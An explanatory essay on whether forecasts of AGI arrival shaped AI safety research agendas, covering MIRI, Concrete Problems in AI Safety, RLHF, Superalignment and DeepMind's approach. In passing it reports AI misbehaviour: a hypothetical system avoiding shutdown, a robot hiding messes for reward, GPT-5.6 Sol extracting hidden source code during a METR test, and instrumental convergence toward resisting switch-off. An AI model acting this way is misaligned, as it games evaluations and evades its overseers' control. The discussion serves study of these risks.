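A commenter on their forum post noticed that effort peaks after the most likely arrival date in all their results, and wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model. The timing can make sense if the field is growing faster than the chance of arrival is falling, because waiting then allows much more research. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which pays for much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large after nine years. But a plan that waits for this growth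 will probably fail if AI arrives early.

A more accurate forecast can be worth a lot to a funder. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, considered a funder who goes from being almost certain of a medium-term date to almost certain of an early one, and changes the spending plan to match. With Cook's best guesses for the other inputs, this made the plan 40% more valuable, and the opposite change made it 20% more valuable. Both gains come from correcting a confident mistake, and moving a median by a year or two would add much less value.

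### Plans that hold across dates

Sarma and colleagues recommend putting more effort into work that is useful no matter when AI arrives, such as testing AI systems, training technical experts in government and tracking what the systems can do. They are wary of the common argument that people should always prepare for early arrival because being unprepared is worse than being overprepared. Taken far enough, that argument would justify almost any precaution. It also leaves out costs that are hard to see, such as research that a badly designed rule prevents.

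If a plan depends on the date, they want its authors to say so and to state in advance what would make them reconsider. Their examples are AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would count against forecasts of late arrival. They advise that such a trigger start a review rather than an automatic response, because none of the many supposed thresholds AI has passed led to a dramatic change in policy, and nobody can specify the right response years ahead.

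They advise basing security measures on the earlier of the plausible dates. Help for displaced workers can start later, but governments need to set up the programmes in advance.

A plan that holds up on every date isn't always the best one. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists choosing the plan with the least regret instead of the one with the greatest impact as a common mistake. With equal leverage, if Elsa chooses A and AI arrives in 2050, she gets 1 when she could have had 3, a regret of 2. If she chooses B and AI arrives early, her regret is 1. To minimise her worst regret, she would therefore choose B even if she gave 2050 only a 1% chance.

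Ord prefers to weigh long projects by the chance that they finish before transformative AI arrives. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value before any adjustment for leverage. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time after considering when transformative AI might arrive.

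In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord recommends that people specialise in different arrival dates, so that the field as a whole prepares for several. Extra work on any one date brings diminishing returns. Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies concentrate on very early arrival and school pupils on later dates, even if they all agree about the probabilities.

If Farid chooses programme B, he could commit to a review once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks. Suppose that happens in 2032, and he then thinks the chance of late arrival is much less than one-third. The one-third threshold applied when B had twelve years left. B now needs only six more, so he should compare the full benefit of finishing it with what his team could otherwise achieve in those six years.

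## Which safety research programmes followed from which expectations

Elsa and Farid chose projects with a formula, but few safety researchers do. Organisations do publish research agendas, which usually describe the kind of AI they expect and sometimes when they expect it. Comparing these agendas with what the organisations did next gives some idea of how much the expected date mattered.

### Superintelligence of unknown design and date

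Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. According to Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Yudkowsky had decided by about 2003 that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to making such machines safe. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical research.

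In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the agent foundations programme. They thought that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away, that nobody knew how it would work, and that most safety work would have to wait for a design. They therefore looked for problems that would arise with almost any very capable system, and expected the solutions to help whether such systems arrived "in ten years or in one hundred years".

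Soares and Fallenstein wanted a description of ideal reasoning in general, similar to the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because the position on the board does not dictate the next move. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly, by listing every possible continuation and working backwards from the final positions. No real computer could complete the list, but the idea helped programmers understand what their practical shortcuts were approximating.

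One problem is how confident a machine should be in mathematical claims that would take too long to prove. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so a machine can't use it to decide how confident to be that some extremely distant digit of pi is a 7. Another problem is how an AI can make predictions about a world that contains it. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of an ideal predictor, the predictor stands outside the world it observes, but a real AI runs on a computer that is part of that world. A third problem is how a system could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

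Soares and Fallenstein left out problems that other researchers were already working on, such as proving programs correct, and work that people could safely hand over to future AI. A capable machine could improve image recognition, for example, but a machine with reasons to deceive its programmers could not be trusted to design methods for stopping deception.

Many people thought MIRI's research programme was too theoretical. A reader of the forum post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced machines existed. Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), suspected that AGI would be too big and complicated for people to prove completely safe, and favoured more work on approximate solutions. He still wanted someone to do MIRI's kind of research, because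 theory has had great practical value in fields such as cryptography and auction design. He also quoted Yudkowsky, who replied to the critics that an idea assuming unlimited computing power is simple enough to put on a whiteboard and show to be wrong, whereas nobody can refute a vague proposal to apply some learning method.

Open Philanthropy examined the programme in 2016 before deciding on a grant. Its four technical advisers and eight outside academics between them reviewed five recent results, and found most of them technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Together, the results seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. That period ends in 2036, and many forecasters now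 expect transformative AI at around that time.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work with its staff. If MIRI was right, the reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the results. The reviews also do not address the advisers' doubt about whether such results would apply to deep learning.

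MIRI was already changing its plans. In 2016 it announced, in *New paper*, a second research agenda, on machine-learning systems, that would take about half its time. In 2017 it moved to research that involved more engineering, but in December 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that this work had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least to prepare the legal and technical means to stop it later.

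Lack of time was only part of the reason. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median respondent expected AGI in nine years, though one expected it in 52. But Bourgon writes that MIRI already expected AGI soon before GPT-4 was released, and that the release made some staff more pessimistic. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It had also lost confidence in its own main research three years earlier.

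One staff member dissented in a note to the announcement, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research than to campaigning. They wanted it to work on questions that regulators would soon face, such as how to measure whether a system meets a safety standard. MIRI did continue some research. A member of its communications team later said it had a new technical governance group and was doing much less work than before on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

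### Human-level AI as a distant prospect

The AAAI ran a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) quotes the group that considered the pace of progress. The group was generally sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively, but still wanted more research on understanding and verifying how complex programs behave, to reduce surprises. Such research would make an autopilot safer even if nobody ever built AGI.

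Russell and colleagues brought short-term and long-term research together by using the same four headings for both:

| Heading | Short-term problem | Long-term problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its specification? | Proving that an operating system will not crash | Proving things about a system that repeatedly rewrites itself |
| Validity: is the specification what people wanted? | A robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that dumps it out and collects it again | A system that misapplies human concepts in radically new situations |
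| Security: can someone misuse or manipulate it? | Attacks on the software that runs vital services | Attacks by the AI system itself |
| Control: can people correct it in operation? | Returning control of a car to its driver | A system that avoids being switched off because that would stop it finishing its task |

The long-term problems differ from the short-term ones in kind as well as scale. For instance, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a powerful formal system from proving in the obvious way that a similar system is reliable. This is a difficulty for an AI checking its own successor, but not for an engineer checking an autopilot.

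Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible chance of building such AI is enough to justify long-term research, even for readers who don't accept an early date. They compared this to insuring a home without expecting a fire. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance argument is a good reason to spend something on long-term safety, but it doesn't help in choosing between MIRI's mathematics and experiments on learning systems.

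Nearly 7,000 people signed an open letter supporting these priorities. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, then asked for research proposals on the same theme. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes plans to award about $6 million in the first wave of a $10 million programme funded by Elon Musk.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave machine-learning researchers five problems that they could start on at once. It illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

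- The robot knocks over a vase because its goal mentions only cleaning.
- It covers up a mess instead of removing it, since its reward depends on the mess it can see.
- Its owner doesn't have time to check every job, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It learned to clean in an office, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

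Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided extreme scenarios in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", though at least four of the six authors had taken part in discussions of early AGI. When Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano reviewed MIRI for Open Philanthropy as advisers, they considered the possibility that deep learning would lead to AGI early. The paper's five problems were a sensible choice whether advanced AI was ten or fifty years away, and they remain relevant. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code during one of METR's tests, it did much the same thing as the paper's cleaning robot, which covers up a mess instead of cleaning it.

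### AGI built from current methods

Later in 2016, Christiano argued in an essay on "prosaic" AI alignment that people might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. "Prosaic" describes the design, and his argument did not depend on AGI arriving soon. If AGI might come from larger versions of existing learning systems, researchers could test safety methods on those systems instead of waiting for an unknown design.

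The best-known result is training from human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A separate neural network learned to predict these choices, and the robot trained to earn high scores from that network. The robot learned to do a backflip without anyone having to write down a definition of one, using about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

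*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) turned this into a wider research programme. It built on MIRI's agendas and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so the theoretical and practical traditions were less separate than their disputes suggest. The programme's main difficulty was that people can compare two backflips at a glance but cannot easily judge a plan for a power station or a 10,000-line program. The proposed solution was to train AI assistants to help people judge such work, then use those judgements to train more capable systems.

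OpenAI applied human feedback to language models, and by 2022 people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. The method then helped make ChatGPT useful to the public. It is probably the most widely used product of safety research, but it also helped attract the customers and investment that have sped up AI development. Someone who expected very capable AI soon could reasonably consider that a serious harm.

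In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic planned for several levels of difficulty in alignment. If alignment is easy, existing methods are nearly good enough, and the main dangers are misuse and effects on society. If it is of medium difficulty, a lot of scientific work might solve it in time. If it is close to impossible, safety researchers can help most by producing convincing evidence of the danger, so that the world can stop developers from building dangerous systems. Anthropic said it did not know which case was true, and proposed a portfolio of research that included studying the internal workings of neural networks and testing for dangerous behaviour.

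The same document forecast that very powerful AI might arrive within a decade in all three cases, so its research priorities varied with the difficulty of the problem, not the date. Anthropic also sells AI models, so the hardest case would require it to argue against its own business, and planning its research portfolio in advance does not guarantee that it would.

### Arrival within years

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling it. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, check that it was trustworthy, and run many copies to work on the rest of the problem.

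Both OpenAI and MIRI expected AI to do much of the later research. MIRI's Soares and Fallenstein had therefore concentrated on the problems they thought nobody could safely delegate to AI, while OpenAI wanted to delegate alignment research itself as soon as possible.

The team published one major experiment on how weak supervisors might train stronger systems. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a model at the level of GPT-2 to label training examples for GPT-4. The labels contained many mistakes, but GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, reaching about the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was encouraging, though people supervising a superintelligence may make different mistakes from those the weaker model made.

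OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into its four-year plan, after Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received the computing power it was promised. The plan did not last long enough to show whether an automated alignment researcher was possible. Its end shows that a company can announce an early date for advanced AI and still not give the related safety research the resources it needs.

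Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is unusually explicit about its assumptions. The table lists each assumption with its main effect on the research.

| Assumption | Effect on the research |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using broadly the present methods | Researchers can study systems that already exist |
| AI will not stop improving at the human level | People will need AI help to supervise work they can't judge alone |
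| The date is uncertain, but powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Developers should be able to put safety methods into use at short notice |
| AI may speed up AI research | Safety research may have to speed up too |
| Capability will not jump far ahead of computing power and research effort | Tests on today's models say something about the next ones |

Only one of the five assumptions is about when AGI will arrive. The last is that capabilities will not jump suddenly. If that is wrong, the approach could fail even if AGI takes until 2060, because a jump would leave developers with tests designed for much weaker systems.

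Shah and colleagues also sketch how their methods could contribute to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. Organisations that expect advanced AI to arrive within years also study how to monitor and contain systems they do not fully trust.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* summarises conflicting views on automated alignment research from memos for the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. Some memo writers consider it a workable strategy, while others doubt that it is a plan at all and ask how it differs from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. As with any research handed over to AI, its value depends largely on whether people can check the results, which a convincing safety case would also require.

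Some people who expect advanced AI to arrive early would rather slow its development to gain time. One respondent to the summit survey wanted slowing or pausing AI to be a separate category and would have given it "much more" support. The respondent accepted that a slowdown or pause would be very hard to achieve, but thought every plan for developing AI at full speed looked fragile.

### Gradual change and present harms

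Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend policies for resilience, which would help institutions absorb and recover from any kind of harm. Their proposals include protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents, giving governments more technical expertise, and helping defenders use AI to find faults in their software. They generally oppose restricting powerful models to a few organisations, because a failure or abuse of power at one of them could then affect everyone.

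This last recommendation depends heavily on their forecast. Wide release would be reckless if a single model could soon help someone cause a catastrophe, but it looks much safer if capabilities spread slowly and defenders have time to adapt. The proposals for reporting and government expertise make sense under either forecast, and people who expect AGI by 2030 often support them.

In November 2015 Tomasik wrote that AI over the coming century would probably develop slowly, and more like the internet than like a set of independent agents. He concluded that work on AGI was somewhat less important than he had thought, and that nearer safety problems would involve assassination drones, computer security and financial crashes. He still supported some of MIRI's work, because he thought people could usefully start on decision theory at any time and early discussion would help the field when it matured.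 He also acknowledged that he might be wrong about the slow pace.

Research on present harms often needs no forecast. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that identified a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A later audit found that all three companies had reduced their error rates. People who expect AGI next year and people who think it impossible can both value that result, though they may disagree about how much of the field's money such work should get.

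### Why "near-term versus long-term" is misleading

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI*, argue that near-term and long-term problems are connected, so it is a mistake to divide these programmes into two camps, as people often do. Methods for making present systems reliable may be the basis for later methods, and the rules and institutions governments create now will affect how they handle more capable AI.

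*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) separates four questions that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine: whether the research is about existing or much more advanced AI, whether the effects will come soon or last into the distant future, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are.

When a capability arrives, when it causes harm, and how certain and extreme that harm is can vary independently. Suppose one researcher studies whether an existing language model could help someone make a pandemic virus. The harm could come next year, but it is uncertain and extreme. Another studies how thirty years of decisions by an existing automated hiring system might widen inequality. That harm is distant and less extreme. The virus researcher would usually be counted in the long-term camp, although the harm she studies could come sooner.

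Two people who argue about "long-term" safety may therefore agree about when AGI will arrive, as Gita and Hugo do, but disagree about whether research on uncertain dangers is worthwhile. The labels still reflect a real competition for money and attention, since a funder can't spend the same grant on both an audit of hiring software and a theory of superintelligence.

### Whether expected dates caused the choices

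People who work on AI safety expect AGI earlier than most AI researchers do. The February 2026 survey covered 59 people due to attend the summit. It defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave it an even chance by 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045, so none fell between 2046 and 2076. In the most recent AI Impacts survey, AI researchers' medians were 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations.

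Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because automating the last 10% of jobs could take much longer than automating the first 90%. The AI Impacts answers are also 14 months older. But much of the gap probably comes from who answered. In a comment on the survey, titotal pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Another commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly for already sharing a certain set of ideas.

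With this much selection, comparing safety leaders with other researchers cannot show that expecting AGI early causes people to choose a particular programme. That expectation may persuade someone to join the field, or joining may expose them to arguments for early dates. The survey includes almost nobody who expects AGI in 2080, so it can't show what such people would study.

Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards putting in fewer. This is the most direct evidence that expected dates affect priorities. Those who expected AGI earlier also tended to think a catastrophe more likely, which could explain some of the difference in priorities. But the correlation between date and estimated risk was only −0.25, so differences in dates would account for about 6%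 of the variation in estimated risk.

The question was also unclear. Some people may have assumed a fixed budget, while others may have voted to expand everything. The organisers had also circulated memos, and several popular ones argued for more work on people using AI to seize power. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for that problem. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

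When 58 respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. Advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States were among the leading choices. These preferences resemble MIRI's turn to policy, and a short deadline is one possible reason. But the question was about additional resources, so respondents may have valued technical research while thinking it already better supplied than the other fields.

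Expecting high-level machine intelligence to be decades away does not seem to make researchers dismiss safety work. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the median forecast for it was 2047, Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that research on reducing risks from AI should have a higher priority. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

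*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two main outlooks. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other as an agent that people might not be able to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. People's interest in safety may therefore depend at least as much on what they think AI will be like, and which arguments they have come across, as on when they expect advanced AI to arrive.

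MIRI's history supports this. Its biggest change, from trying to speed up AI to trying to make it safe, followed a change of mind about whether intelligence brings morality. It dropped its main research from 2017 to 2020 because the work was going badly. Time pressure mattered in 2023, but so did the public's response to MIRI's warnings.

Organisations that expected advanced AI at similar times also chose very different programmes. In 2023 MIRI, OpenAI and Anthropic all thought extremely capable AI could arrive within about ten years. MIRI asked governments to halt development, while the other two continued to build larger models and studied how to make them safe. MIRI thought alignment was much harder than the companies did and, unlike them, did not sell AI models.

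Commercial interest probably has more effect on which programmes survive than on which ones people propose. Training from human feedback made products better and spread through the industry. The Superalignment team worked on systems that did not exist yet and had to compete with products for computing power. Google DeepMind's preference for methods that developers can use at short notice makes sense if advanced AI arrives soon, but it also suits a company that releases new models every few months, so we can't tell from the preference alone which reason mattered more.

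Funding seems to have affected the size of programmes more than their direction. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year in 2016, enough for four to six more researchers, but gave it $500,000. MIRI continued with both of its agendas. The broad view in the summit memos is that the field now lacks talented people more than money.

The strongest rival explanation is tractability, meaning how easily researchers can make progress on a problem. In 2014 safety researchers had no systems resembling AGI to experiment on, so theory was one of the few things they could do. By 2017 they could train simulated robots from human judgements, and a few years later they could study language models that followed instructions. A researcher who had expected AGI in 2040 throughout would still have had good reason to move from theory to experiments. But the same advances led many people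 to expect AGI sooner, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Expected arrival dates for AI do not always explain which research received funding. Open Philanthropy took seriously the possibility that AI would arrive early through deep learning, and its advisers thought MIRI's theory would be of little use in that case. It nevertheless increased its support for MIRI, recommending $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*) and then about $2.65 million over two (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*). With the 2016 grant, the total came to $6.9 million.

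Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI because it was unsure of its own judgement, wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and thought MIRI had done good in the past that nobody could have predicted. These reasons had little to do with when advanced AI might arrive. The grants are also consistent with Ord's advice to weigh slow projects by their chance of finishing in time.

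Christiano also fits the pattern poorly, because he argued for working on current methods but later turned to a mathematical project on "heuristic arguments", which aims to explain the behaviour of neural networks more formally. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticises this work much as others had criticised MIRI's, on the grounds that progress in deep learning has come from experiments and not from theory. Tomasik, who thought AGI was very far away, supported research on decision theory, and Nesov recommends the same research to people who expect AI soon.

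A better test would be to survey the same researchers every year about their expected dates and preferred projects. If those who moved their forecasts earlier after METR's report on Anthropic changed projects more often than those who didn't, the change in forecast would be a likely cause. The summit survey covered each person only once, so it can't distinguish a change of mind from a long-standing difference between researchers.
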